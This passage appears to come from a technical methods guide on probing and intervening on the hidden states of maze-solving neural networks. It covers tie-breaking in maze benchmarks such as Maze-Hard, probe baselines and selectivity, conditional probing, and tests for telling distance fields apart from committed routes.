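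Despite this gain, the new networks generalised less well to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match their behaviour to any algorithm. Maze size and the number of loops are also hard to vary separately with this generator, because larger mazes have more walls that could open. A 49 × 49 picture has 576 such walls, which gives nearly six loops on average at p = 0.01, compared with 0.16 in a 9 × 9 picture. A test of commitment requires a network that can solve mazes with loops, so training should include them. The experimenter should also confirm that the network finds shortest paths before testing how it chooses among them.

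### When the score tests a tie-breaking convention

Adding loops to a maze can create several shortest paths, which complicates scoring. Supervised maze datasets usually store one solution per maze, and exact-match scoring counts only that solution as correct. A network can therefore find a shortest path and still fail because it broke a tie differently from the program that made the labels.

Maze-Hard, introduced with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a looped model, is a set of 30 × 30 mazes with shortest paths of at least 110 steps. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports that most of these mazes have more than one shortest path, and *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) puts the number for a typical maze in the millions. Twenty successive two-way ties are enough to produce 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million.

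Davis and colleagues scored HRM and the smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in both ways:

| Network | Any shortest path | Stored path only |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 84.6% | 16.7% |
| TRM | 91.9% | 84.5% |

For about 68 per cent of the mazes, HRM drew a shortest path that differed from the stored one. These paths count as errors under exact match, so HRM scores poorly by that measure.

TRM matched the stored path in 84.5 per cent of mazes, which is surprising because Huang and colleagues call that path arbitrary. If a random draw had settled twenty ties in a maze, a network would match all of them about once in a million attempts. The labels therefore probably follow a rule that a network can learn, such as a fixed order in which the labelling program examined neighbours. Schultz and colleagues' pedestrian arrows also depended on such an order.

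Rotating and reflecting mazes would make a tie-breaking rule of this kind inconsistent across the copies. If the labels prefer right over down at a tie, the labels for a copy turned by 90 degrees have a different preference. The HRM network in the table was trained on rotated and reflected copies and the TRM network was not, which may account for much of the gap in exact match. When Davis and colleagues trained TRM with these copies, its best score fell from 91.9 to 21.3 per cent, even though they accepted any shortest path. Conflicting labels may therefore make the network worse at finding any shortest path. But training with the same copies raised HRM's best score slightly, from 82.2 to 84.6 per cent, so conflicting labels can't fully explain TRM's drop.

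To remove the ties, Huang and colleagues used Maze-Unique, a set of tree mazes whose paths average 119.75 steps, slightly longer than the 113.79 in Maze-Hard. Networks trained on Maze-Unique improved when they ran for more iterations, while those trained on Maze-Hard stayed level or got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues caution that differences in model size and set-up rule out a direct comparison. Maze-Unique is good for measuring whether a network can solve mazes, but it can't show whether the network has chosen a route, because each maze has only one path from start to goal.

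The alternative is to keep the ties and accept every shortest path. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) does this for Maze-Hard, showing a maze with two different 111-step solutions, and reports an accuracy of 94.07 per cent for its own networks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read mazes from images, lists at most 50 shortest paths per maze in advance, but the open 5 × 5 grid has 70 between opposite corners. A checker can avoid the list by confirming that the answer is a connected path from the start to the goal and that its length equals the start's distance to the goal.

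Training labels can also determine what a researcher finds in a network. Davis and colleagues trained their own network with up to 512 sampled shortest paths per maze. A cell counted as a correct part of the answer if it was on at least one sampled path that agreed with the cells already fixed. This target approximates the route set before any cell is fixed, and narrows to one path as the network fixes more cells. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent when each maze had a single stored path. Decoding a route set from such a network would be unsurprising, because its training target approximated one.

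### Building a test set

A loop is necessary for a tie but doesn't guarantee one on the agent's path. Every loop on a grid has an even number of cells, because its steps alternate between black and white squares if the grid is colored like a chessboard. In a maze with one loop, the only cell on the loop with a tie is therefore the one opposite the cell nearest the goal. If the agent's shortest path misses that cell, there is no other equally short path. To find useful mazes, the experimenter can compute the distance field, count the shortest paths from the start, and keep the mazes with two or more.

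The routes should also be clearly different. On open floor, two shortest paths may differ only in whether the agent moves right or down first at one corner. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) defines a suitable measure of overlap, the average share of a path's steps that another shortest path also uses. Two eight-step paths that differ at one corner score 0.75, while the two routes round the ring score 0.

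The next thing to get right is the tie's position. On the ring, the tie is at the start, where the network has to output right or down immediately. Its hidden state may then contain the choice only because the next move is ready for output. The following maze puts the tie, T, four steps away:

```
# # # # . . . . .
# # # # . # # # .
S . . . T # # # G
# # # # . # # # .
# # # # . . . . .
```

The first four moves are forced, and from T both ways round take eight steps. During those four moves, an agent that stores distances and breaks ties on arrival has no preference for up or down, while an agent with a committed route has one from the start. Lengthening the corridor shows how far before T the choice appears. For a network that draws the whole path at once, the test must instead compare early and late iterations. The interval before the network reaches a solution may be short, as *Are Your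 Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM nearly always reaches its solution very early on Maze-Hard.

Placing T at the end of a corridor also makes the agent turn whichever route it takes. If it could go straight on at the tie, a habit of going straight would look like a choice of route.

The mazes must also separate the true distance from the straight-line distance. The maze above does this, but the ring does not. At T, the distance counted in rows and columns is 4, while the true distance is 8, and neither correct move reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. An experiment with reinforcement learning shows that cells like this can be rare in an unselected sample.

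Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to place positions in an abstract space where distance reflects how hard it is to get from one position to another. In a U-shaped maze, they compared an existing method, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), with their own variant (DCP), which also feeds the direction and distance in that space to the part of the agent that chooses actions. They separately examined 2,336 of the 100,128 pairs of positions and goals (2.3 per cent), in which heading straight for the goal conflicted with the first move of a shortest path.

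On those pairs, moving to reduce the learned distance gave a correct first move 70.9 per cent of the time for DCP and 64.7 per cent for CRL. These figures describe the learned distances, not the agents' behaviour. They are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 10.1 points, so the 6.2-point difference has a standard error of about 5 and is weak evidence that DCP's distances are better. The methods differed more clearly in how well their distances correlated with true path distance, at 0.756 for DCP and 0.471 for CRL. But DCP's distances also had a correlation of 0.690 with straight-line distance, and in an open room the two correlations differed by less than 0.001. A high correlation with path distance can therefore come largely from mazes, or parts of mazes, where walls hardly matter, so Swaminathan and colleagues were right to report the conflicting pairs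 separately.

Finally, the set needs mirror images to detect a fixed bias toward one direction. The T maze is symmetric from top to bottom, so a deterministic network always goes the same way, and its choice doesn't show why. Opening the cell (1,6), just below the upper route, adds a dead end without changing the length of either route. The mirror image has its dead end beside the lower route instead. If the network goes up in both mazes, it has a bias toward up, but if it takes the route without the dead end in both, its choice follows the maze's shape.

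If the network preferred to go up, a probe could score well at predicting the coming turn by always outputting "up", without using the hidden state. Mirror pairs don't remove every such shortcut, because reflection preserves some properties of a route, including its number of turns and how close it stays to the goal. The experimenter should therefore first try to predict the network's choices from these properties. A probe on the hidden state has to beat that baseline before its success counts as evidence of a stored choice.

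### How many ties are enough

Suppose a probe predicts which way the network will turn at n ties from mazes that played no part in training the probe. If the network takes each way equally often, guessing is right half the time, and the standard error of the guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

For n = 400 the standard error is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of guessers would score between 45 and 55 per cent, so a guesser could easily score 52 but would be very unlikely to reach 60. A test of this size has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a probe whose true accuracy is 57 per cent. The experimenter would need about 780 ties to detect a true accuracy of 55 per cent as reliably.

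The calculation assumes that the ties are independent, but the two members of a mirror pair are not, and several ties in one maze may not be either. If a probe is always right or wrong on both members of a pair together, 400 ties in 200 pairs are only as informative as 200 independent ties, and the standard error rises to 3.5 points. Unbalanced choices also raise the baseline. If a network goes up at 60 per cent of ties, a probe has to beat 60 per cent rather than 50.

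Researchers often try a probe at many iterations and layers and report only the best accuracy, which inflates the result. If 50 independent probes all guessed on 400 ties, the best would score about 55.6 per cent on average. Choosing the iteration and layer on one group of mazes and measuring accuracy on another avoids this problem.

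## Probing a hidden state for a field and for a route

The experimenter runs the network on each test maze, saves the hidden state after every iteration and trains probes on the saved states. The target for each free cell can be the distance to the goal, the move to make there, or whether the cell is on the route the network later takes. A stored field and a stored route should give different results on these targets, provided the probe is too small to solve the maze by itself.

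### Targets and labels

If the hidden state has 32 numbers per cell, a linear probe for distance is

d̂(c) = w · h(c) + b,

where h(c) stands for the 32 numbers at cell c. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every cell of every maze, so the probe has only 33 fitted numbers. A probe for the move computes one such score for each of the four directions and predicts the direction with the highest score. A probe for the route computes a single score and predicts that the cell is on the route if the score is positive.

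Flood-fill supplies the distance labels. For the move, the experimenter can accept any direction that lowers the distance and leave ties out of the training data, so that the probe isn't penalised for breaking a tie differently. The route labels have to come from the route the network produced, not from the solution stored with the maze. On Maze-Hard, HRM usually drew a different shortest path from the stored one, so a probe trained on the stored paths would have had the wrong labels for most of the mazes. With an agent that moves, the experimenter should use the hidden state from before the first move, because the agent's later positions reveal part of the route.

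### Splits and baselines

All cells of a maze should go into the same group, either training or test. On a grid, neighbouring cells differ in distance by exactly one, so a flexible probe that has seen most of a maze can fill in the rest without reading any distances from the hidden state. A maze and its mirror image also belong in the same group.

A probe's score on new mazes still needs a baseline. One baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input. If the probe sees a single cell, this baseline is weak, because the input at that cell shows only that the cell is free. Adding the coordinates of the cell and the goal strengthens it. On the ring, a linear probe on the coordinates would be perfect. Another baseline is the same probe trained on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture and number of iterations. Even random weights mix information about the surrounding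 walls into each cell's activations, which may be enough to predict short distances.

The experimenter can also train the probe on shuffled labels. Shuffling the distances of individual cells would make the task unrealistically irregular, so it is better to give each maze the whole distance field of another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does the equivalent for sequence-processing networks, swapping whole series of labels between sequences in ten permutations for each of three trained models. On Parity, a two-way task, probes trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent accuracy, while probes trained on the true labels reached at least 99.97 per cent. If a maze probe trained on shuffled labels did better on test mazes than a guess based on each cell's position, information had probably leaked between the training and test groups.

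Shuffled labels don't measure how much a probe can memorise, because memorising the shuffled fields of the training mazes doesn't help it on the test mazes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels that also apply to the test data. Their real task was to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

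A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random labels with 71.2 per cent. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to distinguish what a probe has found from what it could have learned by itself.

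In a maze, the pattern of walls around a cell can take the place of the word. Each of a free cell's eight neighbours is either wall or free, so there are 256 possible patterns. The experimenter gives each pattern a random number, uses the same numbers in all mazes, and trains the probe to predict them. If the probe predicts them well, it can memorise a table of local patterns, and its success at predicting short distances would be less impressive.

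Selectivity can also rank iterations differently from accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that the first layer of their language model gave higher accuracy than the second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0 points. They suggest that the word itself was easier to identify in the first layer. Early iterations of a maze solver may likewise contain a clearer copy of the walls than later ones, which would help a probe there for reasons unrelated to planning.

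### Why off-route cells need their own score

The maze from the previous section, with the tie T at the end of a corridor, has twenty free cells, and the agent's route uses thirteen of them, counting the start and the goal. A probe that gave the right distance only on the route would still be right in 65 per cent of cells, and a timed route alone could produce this result. Correct distances in the other seven cells would point to a field, since a route cannot supply them.

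Even so, some off-route cells are easy to guess. If a dead end opens beside a route cell at distance 5, its first cell is at distance 6, and a network that updates each cell from its neighbours may pass the 5 to that cell. The experimenter should therefore group off-route cells by how far they are from the route. If accuracy falls sharply after the first one or two cells, the probe is probably extrapolating from the route, whereas a complete field should give accurate distances throughout the maze.

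The move probe serves the same purpose in those seven cells off the route, where a direction map gives a correct move for every cell and a committed route gives none.

### How much the probe can work out for itself

A probe can decode the correct move at an off-route cell even if the network has not stored a move there. If the activations encode distances to the goal, a probe that takes the activations at the cell and its four neighbours as input can score each direction by the negative of that neighbour's distance. The neighbour nearest the goal then gets the highest score. The probe is still linear, since any linear classifier of this kind chooses the highest of its four scores, but it has turned a distance field into a direction map.

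Restricting the probe to one cell makes it harder for the probe to work out the move by comparing distances, but doesn't rule this out. A network that performs sweeps has to bring the neighbours' distances into each cell to take their minimum. If copies remain in the cell's activations, even a one-cell probe can compare them. Decoding the move with a one-cell probe is therefore good evidence that the direction is available at that cell, but weaker evidence that the network has chosen it.

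Working out the route from a distance field takes much longer. To decide whether the top right corner of the T maze is on the route, a decoder has to break the tie at T and then follow the falling distances for six steps. In Maze-Hard, tracing the full path one cell at a time takes at least 110 steps. A probe that reads only one cell and its neighbours cannot trace the route. A large probe that reads the whole hidden state might, because, as Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve all of the input.

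The table shows what a linear probe on a single cell should find if the hidden state contains only the listed content and no copies from neighbouring cells.

| Content | Distance off the route | Move off the route | Which of two equal routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance field | yes | no, needs neighbours | no |
| Direction map | no, needs tracing | yes | no, needs tracing |
| Committed route | no | no | yes |

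Small probes can miss information that is encoded in a more complicated way, so a negative result is worth repeating with a somewhat larger probe. *Refit the Probe* includes this check, and probes with a hidden layer did no better where its linear probes did poorly.

### Two distance fields that look like a route

There is a way for a one-cell linear probe to find what looks like a route when the network has not chosen one. Suppose the activations at each cell c contain both the distance to the goal, d(c), and the distance from the start, s(c). The two add up to D, the length of a shortest route from start to goal, only in cells of the route set. Everywhere else on a grid the sum is larger by at least 2, because any two paths between the same cells differ in length by an even number. The score

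D + 1 − s(c) − d(c)

is therefore positive on the route set and negative elsewhere. It is a weighted sum of three numbers, so a linear probe can compute it if D is also available at the cell or is the same in all the mazes.

When an agent takes the upper route around the ring, its route includes cell (0,2) but not (2,0). Both cells are two steps from the start and six from the goal, so the distances sum to 8 for each, and the probe flags both branches.

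Overall accuracy can hide this error. Suppose the T maze were part of a larger maze with 80 more cells, all in dead ends. The probe would correctly reject those 80 cells, accept the thirteen on the route, and wrongly accept only the seven cells of the other branch. It would score 93 per cent without containing any information about which way the network was going to turn. In a tree maze it would score 100 per cent, because the route set and the route are the same there.

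To avoid this mistake, the experimenter should score the probe only on cells that belong to some shortest routes but not all. The T maze has fourteen such cells, seven on each branch. The sum of distances classifies all fourteen as on the route, but only seven are, so it does no better than guessing.

A network could plausibly hold distances from both the start and the goal, since searching from both ends is a standard way to find a path. In the 2023 experiment with a convolutional maze solver, positive values spread from the start as well as from the goal. Distances from the start also resemble a timed route, because an agent on a shortest route reaches each cell at a time equal to its distance from the start. The two again differ on the branch not taken, where the cell (2,0) has a start distance of 2 but an agent on the upper route never reaches it.

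### Asking what the hidden state adds to the field

In each T maze, a probe can also predict whether the network will turn up or down at T, which is a simpler target than the membership of every cell. If the hidden state already contains the choice several steps before the agent arrives, a probe should predict the turn better than the distance field allows. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for such comparisons. It uses two probes of the same design, giving one a baseline and the other the baseline together with the activations. The difference between their scores is what the activations contribute.

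The baseline here is the maze's walls and its exact distance field, which the experimenter computes. Suppose a probe given only this baseline predicts 60 per cent of the turns, because the network takes routes with a certain shape slightly more often. If adding the hidden state at T raises this to 90 per cent, the state contributes 30 percentage points. The remaining uncertainty about each turn falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits, assuming that each probe's confidence in its predictions matches their accuracy.

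Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of a probe on the hidden state alone can be misleading. Suppose a network stores only its choice at each tie, and the target is the correct move at every cell. The field predicts the move at most cells but not at ties, while the hidden state predicts it only at ties. Because ties are rare, the hidden state would score much lower than the field, and the difference would be negative. Conditional probing credits the hidden state for the ties because the second probe also receives the field.

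Hewitt and colleagues found that the choice of method affected a comparison between two layers of a language model. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech in the earlier layer and 0.16 in the later one, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half the apparent loss between the layers therefore concerned information that was already available from the word itself.

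A sufficiently powerful probe could predict a deterministic network's turn from the baseline alone. Conditional probing therefore fixes the type of probe in advance and measures how much better probes of that type predict the turn when they are given the hidden state as well as the baseline.

A gain of 30 points would still have more than one explanation. If the network always avoids the branch with a dead end beside it, the hidden state might contain only the dead end's position, in a form the probe can easily use. The probe would then predict the turn from its cause, before the network had chosen a branch. Adding the dead end's position to the baseline rules out this explanation. A direction map, or a distance field with a stored tie-breaking preference, would also produce a gain. Conditional probing can therefore show that a choice is available early, but not that the hidden state contains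 a whole route.

### Distance, value and discounting

A probe for distance can fail because the network encodes the same information as discounted value. With γ = 0.95, cells at distances 10 and 11 have values of 0.599 and 0.569, a difference of 0.030. At distances 50 and 51, the values are 0.077 and 0.073, a difference of 0.004. An error of 0.01 in the decoded value therefore corresponds to a third of a step near distance 10 and more than two and a half steps near distance 50.

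If a probe is trained to predict value, its average error can make a short-range map look complete, because distant cells have similar values and confusing them adds little to the error. Converting the predictions back into steps and reporting the error separately for near and far cells shows how far the map extends.

The reverse problem arises if the network encodes value and the probe predicts distance. Distance is a logarithm of value, so a straight line fits the relationship between them well over a short range and badly over a long one. Hewitt and colleagues treat the form of a probe as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a quantity. For mazes, this means probing for both distance and value, with several discount factors for value, before concluding that the hidden state contains no field.

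A probe's success is less informative when the network was trained to estimate value. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a value output beside the one that selects moves, and training shapes the hidden state to make both accurate. If the value output is a weighted sum of activations, a linear probe can match it by using the same weights. If the only reward is at the goal, the agent's distance to the goal then becomes decodable too, whether or not it influences the moves. An untrained network would fail this test, so comparing against one does not reveal the problem. But the value output covers only the agent's current cell, and training it does not guarantee that distances for the rest of the maze can be read from the same hidden state.

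### A decodable value that did not explain the choices

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for value in a transformer that was not trained to predict it. They trained the model to navigate new environments, without changing its weights, using a record of another agent's exploration. Each step in the record gives a place, an action, the next place and any reward. The model is then given its current place and must output the best action. Every environment represents its places by new random vectors, so the model cannot recognise them from training. The transformer has three layers and no recurrent hidden state, so Fang and Rajan probed the activations that the model computes for the current place.

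One set of environments was an open 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. Fang and Rajan used 600 tasks, fitting linear probes on 90 per cent of them and testing on the rest. The probes predicted value well. With γ = 0.8, the error in the final layer was as low as 0.04, about the difference in value between being seven and eight steps from the reward. The error was lowest at γ = 0.4, but as Fang and Rajan note, value at that setting is of little use for navigation. Every cell four or more steps away has a value below 0.03.

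They then replaced the number of steps in the formula with the straight-line distance, and the error fell. The agent cannot move diagonally, so values based on straight-line distance are wrong for choosing actions. They concluded that the probe had found the layout of the grid, not a value function. This is probably right, but straight-line values have a narrower range at γ = 0.8 (0.28 to 1, compared with 0.17 to 1 for true values), which tends to produce smaller errors. Comparing the share of variance explained would have been fairer.

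Their other findings support the same conclusion. By the second layer, linear probes could recover the model's position to within one cell and the angle from there to the reward. Blocking access to records near the current position or the reward made that layer's contribution worse. Fang and Rajan propose that the model computes the angle and moves in that direction, which works on an open grid because there are no walls.

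The other environments were branching mazes with up to 127 places and no loops. In these mazes, the probes could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the agent through the maze. At γ = 0.8, the probes explained at most 53 per cent of the variance.

Fang and Rajan also tested for path planning, assuming that a model planning a path has to consult the places along it. They estimated how much each recorded step contributed to the chosen action and found that steps near the current place and near the reward mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. In a separate test, they blocked the model from looking up a given place on the path when it made its decision. Blocking intermediate places did not harm the decision in either type of environment.

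These results count against a search through the maze at decision time, but not against a route stored beforehand. In the branching mazes, the best action is to go back towards the root, except at six places on the path from the root to the reward. Fang and Rajan found that the model marks recorded steps on this path while it processes the record. At decision time, it only has to check the records of its current place to see whether that place is marked. The marks amount to a stored path from the root to the reward, which a test for intermediate places at decision time would miss. Because the mazes have no loops, the model also never has to choose between equal routes.

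### Positions up to a hundred steps ahead

A distance field does not specify where an agent will be, so a probe for the agent's future positions might seem to avoid these difficulties. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on agents that search for food and water and avoid predators in a 96 × 96 arena. Each agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. Its recurrent network has a hidden state of 512 numbers and was also trained to predict the agent's position relative to where the episode began.

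Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each interval into the past or future, using the first 75 per cent of each episode for training and the rest for testing. From the current hidden state, the probes could predict the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps ahead or back, better than a baseline derived from how far the agents usually move. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memory and planning over long periods.

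However, predicting a future position doesn't require a plan. The current position is already a good guide to where the agent will be, especially because the agents slept for about a quarter of the time and could not move while asleep. The agents also occasionally returned to their starting point, so a probe could do better than guessing that an agent stays put by predicting that one far from the start will later be somewhat nearer to it.

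The probes for past and future positions relied on partly different activations, and the difference grew with the interval. This result is harder to explain by the current position alone. The agent's direction of travel could account for at least some of it, since an agent moving east was probably farther west before and will probably be farther east later. Conditional probing could test this, with the current position, the direction of travel and the recent moves as the baseline. If adding the hidden state improved on that baseline, that would be better evidence that the hidden state contains information about a route.

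Linear probes could not decode positions relative to the agent itself, although a route from the agent's present location would also determine them. The activations might still encode them in a form that these probes miss. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-prediction task from training, the probes for positions relative to the start also fell to chance. The task had made those positions decodable, much as a value output makes distance decodable. The information was probably useful too, because agents trained without the task did worse in large arenas.

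### Reading distances without training a probe

If a network's activations are already distances to known places, the experimenter can avoid training a probe altogether. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues describe a goal g by its distances from a set of landmarks a₁, …, a_K. They recover the distance from any state s to the goal by what they call min-plus decoding:

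d̂(s, g) = min over i of [d(s, aᵢ) + d(aᵢ, g)].

Each sum is the length of a trip from s to g by way of a landmark, and the smallest sum equals the true distance if some landmark lies on a shortest path. With landmarks at the top right and bottom left corners of the ring, the formula gives the correct distance from start to goal, 4 + 4 = 8. The true distance from (0,1) to (0,3) is 2, but the formula gives 3 + 1 = 4 because the trip goes past (0,3) to the corner and comes back. When Sakib and colleagues made every cell a landmark, the decoded distances matched the true ones to within a millionth.

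They chose this method because the scores of trained probes did not separate good goal descriptions from bad ones. In one large maze, a probe with hidden layers scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received the goal's two coordinates, a random transformation of the goal or a learned description. In a fixed maze, the coordinates determine every distance, and the probe could learn the maze during training. Testing on new mazes would make this much harder.

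Min-plus decoding can be used in fewer cases than a probe, because the experimenter has to know which numbers are distances and which landmarks they refer to, and an ordinary hidden state isn't labeled this way. The formula also does some of the computation itself, since it finds the best landmark for every pair of places, even pairs whose distances the network has never combined.

Sakib and colleagues then tested whether better distances lead to better navigation. They trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot in the large maze, giving them exact, learned or random descriptions of the goal. The random descriptions identified the goal but contained no information about distance. With one of the two learning algorithms, agents reached the goal in 30.0 per cent of attempts with exact descriptions, 32.2 per cent with learned ones and 31.9 per cent with random ones, differences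 well within the variation between training runs. Of nine comparisons between exact and learned descriptions in various mazes, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact distances and one favoured the learned ones. An agent's input can thus contain perfectly decodable distances that make little difference to what it does. Similarly, removing what probes had found in HRM's hidden state had no more effect than random controls.

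One version of the agent had an attention mechanism that weighted the landmarks, so it could in principle have carried out min-plus decoding itself. In two training runs, the landmark that the formula would select received 1.59 and 1.43 times the weight expected by chance, but the landmark nearest the goal received more, 2.52 and 1.85 times, wherever the agent was. Sakib and colleagues concluded that the agent was attending to the area around the goal and not computing a path to it.

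## Intervening on the hidden state to separate a field from a route

A probe may decode distances from the hidden state that the network does not use, so the experimenter also has to change the hidden state or move the agent, and then observe its behavior. Two such tests together separate the four contents. The start-swap test keeps the hidden state and moves the agent to an off-route cell. The same-maze donor test keeps the agent in place and replaces its hidden state with one from a run that took the other of two equally short routes through the same maze.

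| | Right move from an off-route cell | No right move from an off-route cell |
|---|---|---|
| Copied state changes the branch | direction map | committed route |
| Copied state does not change the branch | distance field or value map | route set |

### Deriving the table on the ring

Suppose an agent normally follows the upper route round the ring. After the network finishes iterating, but before the agent's first move, the experimenter puts the agent at (2,0), on the lower route. The correct move from there is down. A distance field gives this move, because the distance is 5 at (3,0), the cell below, and 7 at (1,0), the cell above. A direction map also gives it, because the arrow at (2,0) points down. A route set includes both neighbours, so an agent that steps to any cell in the set has no basis for choosing between them. A committed route includes neither. If the network stores that route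 as a list of moves, the agent's next move is right, into the wall.

Some off-route cells are better than others for this test. At (4,3) the goal is adjacent and belongs to every route, so even an agent with a committed route may move correctly. At (1,0) the only neighbour on the upper route is the start, so an agent that tries to rejoin its route goes up, which is wrong. Guessing is right half the time on the ring, so the test needs many mazes. It also needs cells where the right move increases the straight-line distance to the goal, which the ring doesn't have. The maze with the tie T at the end of a corridor has such a cell just below T. The right move there is down, but an agent that heads straight for the goal or tries to rejoin the upper route goes up.

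After the experimenter moves the agent and keeps the hidden state, the output head has to receive the agent's new position. If the position enters only through the input picture, the network must run at least one more iteration, and it might use that iteration to work out a new route. To check for this, the experimenter can run the network from a blank hidden state for the same number of iterations. If the network needs ten iterations to find the right move from a blank state but only one from the kept state, the kept state already contained most of the information needed to choose that move.

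For the donor test, suppose that one run goes right from the start and another goes down, with the same walls, goal and distances. Before the agent moves, the experimenter copies the second run's hidden state into the first. If the states contain only a distance field, the copy replaces the 7s at (0,1) and (1,0) with 7s. If they contain only the route set, it replaces sixteen marked cells with the same sixteen. In both cases, whatever broke the tie before, such as a random draw in the output head, breaks it again, and the copy has no effect on which way the agent goes. If the states contain direction maps, their arrows at the start must differ because the runs left it in different directions, so the copy turns that arrow from right to down. If they contain committed routes, the copy replaces one route with another that differs in fourteen cells. The agent goes down in both of these cases.

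A hidden state with mixed contents can be mistaken for a direction map. It gives the same results if it contains a distance field and a stored preference for one direction when distances tie, or if it contains a complete distance field and a separate route.

### Blocking one route and then the other

The paired-block test can help with the second of these mixtures without editing the hidden state. The experimenter runs the network on two copies of the maze, one with a wall added on the route the agent takes and the other with a wall added at the mirror-image position on the alternative route. The experimenter then measures how much each wall changes the hidden state.

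On the ring, a wall at (4,2) cuts the lower route, and the cells between the start and the wall now lead to the goal only by way of the start:

```
no wall                wall at (4,2)
 8  7  6  5  4          8  7  6  5  4
 7  #  #  #  3          9  #  #  #  3
 6  #  #  #  2         10  #  #  #  2
 5  #  #  #  1         11  #  #  #  1
 4  3  2  1  0         12 13  #  1  0
```

Five distances change: (1,0) goes from 7 to 9, (2,0) from 6 to 10, (3,0) from 5 to 11, (4,0) from 4 to 12 and (4,1) from 3 to 13. A wall at (2,4) does the same to the five mirror-image cells. For an agent on the upper route, the number of entries that change, leaving out the cell that becomes wall, is:

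| Content | Wall at (4,2), on the other route | Wall at (2,4), on the agent's route |
|---|---|---|
| Distance field | 5 | 5 |
| Route set | 6 | 6 |
| Direction map | 5 | 6 |
| Committed route | 0 | 13 |

The direction map has one extra change because the arrow at the start must also turn. The wall at (4,2) does not change the committed route. When a wall closes the route's own branch, six cells besides the walled one leave the route and seven join it. A network that fills in dead ends removes six cells in either case, so it behaves like a route set here.

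The two changes can be summarized by dividing their difference by their sum. The result is 0 for the field and the route set, 0.09 for the direction map and 1 for the committed route. A state with both a field and a separate route would have 5 changes in one case and 18 in the other, giving 0.57. These values count every changed entry equally, but the experimenter measures a distance between two sets of activations, and a network might encode a route in much larger numbers than a field, or the reverse. Results near 0 or 1 are therefore easier to interpret than results in between.

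A trained network may also treat mirror images differently. Its activations may respond more strongly to a wall on the right than to one at the bottom, even if the network stores only distances. If the agent takes the lower route in some runs, the experimenter can repeat the test on those runs with the same two walls. The wall that was on the agent's route is now on the other route, so averaging the results for the two routes cancels any effect of the wall's position.

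Putting in the wall before the run begins is simplest. If the wall appears halfway through, a correct field takes time to adjust, because each cell beyond the start first updates from neighbours whose distances are also out of date. On the ring, the distances need nine sweeps to settle after a wall appears at (4,2). An experimenter who measured after two sweeps would find only two cells changed, and might conclude that the network held a route.

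### Two routes through the same maze

The donor test requires two runs that take different routes through the same maze, but a deterministic network always takes the same route. To get different routes, the experimenter can start the network from random activations or add noise to the hidden state as it runs. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) ran up to 100 copies of TRM on each puzzle without retraining it, adding Gaussian noise to the hidden state in every round of computation.

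Without noise, TRM drew a shortest path in 90.8 per cent of the 1,000 Maze-Hard test mazes, and at least one of 100 noisy runs did so in 98.0 per cent. This increase could come entirely from mazes where the run without noise failed, so it doesn't show that noise leads to alternative routes. The matches with the stored path give better evidence. Without noise, TRM matched that path in 83.8 per cent of mazes, and at least one noisy run matched it in 95.7 per cent, an increase of 11.9 points. Mazes where TRM found no shortest path without noise can account for at most 9.2 of those points. So in at least 2.7 per cent of the mazes, about 27, the run without noise drew one shortest path and a noisy run drew another. The true share may be much higher. But the two paths may differ at only one corner, and the donor test requires routes that are clearly apart.

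Sghaier and colleagues saw more of this variety in N-Queens, a puzzle that involves placing queens on a board so that none attacks another. Many of their test boards had several correct completions, and different runs settled on different ones. Of the runs that reached a correct completion on 500 large boards, 98.2 per cent still had the same one after 32 rounds, although noise disturbed the hidden state in every round. A commitment should be this stable, but the stability is less remarkable in TRM than in some other networks, because TRM carries its current answer from one round to the next and can simply leave it unchanged.

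Sampling from the output works much less well than adding noise to the hidden state. When Sghaier and colleagues sampled each part of the answer separately from TRM's output probabilities, 100 attempts raised the share of pencil puzzles solved at least once from 81.2 to only 81.5 per cent. Noise in the hidden state raised it to 96.0 per cent. The ring shows the problem with sampling each part separately. Suppose a network that draws the whole path gives each of the fourteen cells between start and goal a probability of one half. Independent draws would then produce exactly one of the two routes once in 8,192 attempts on average.

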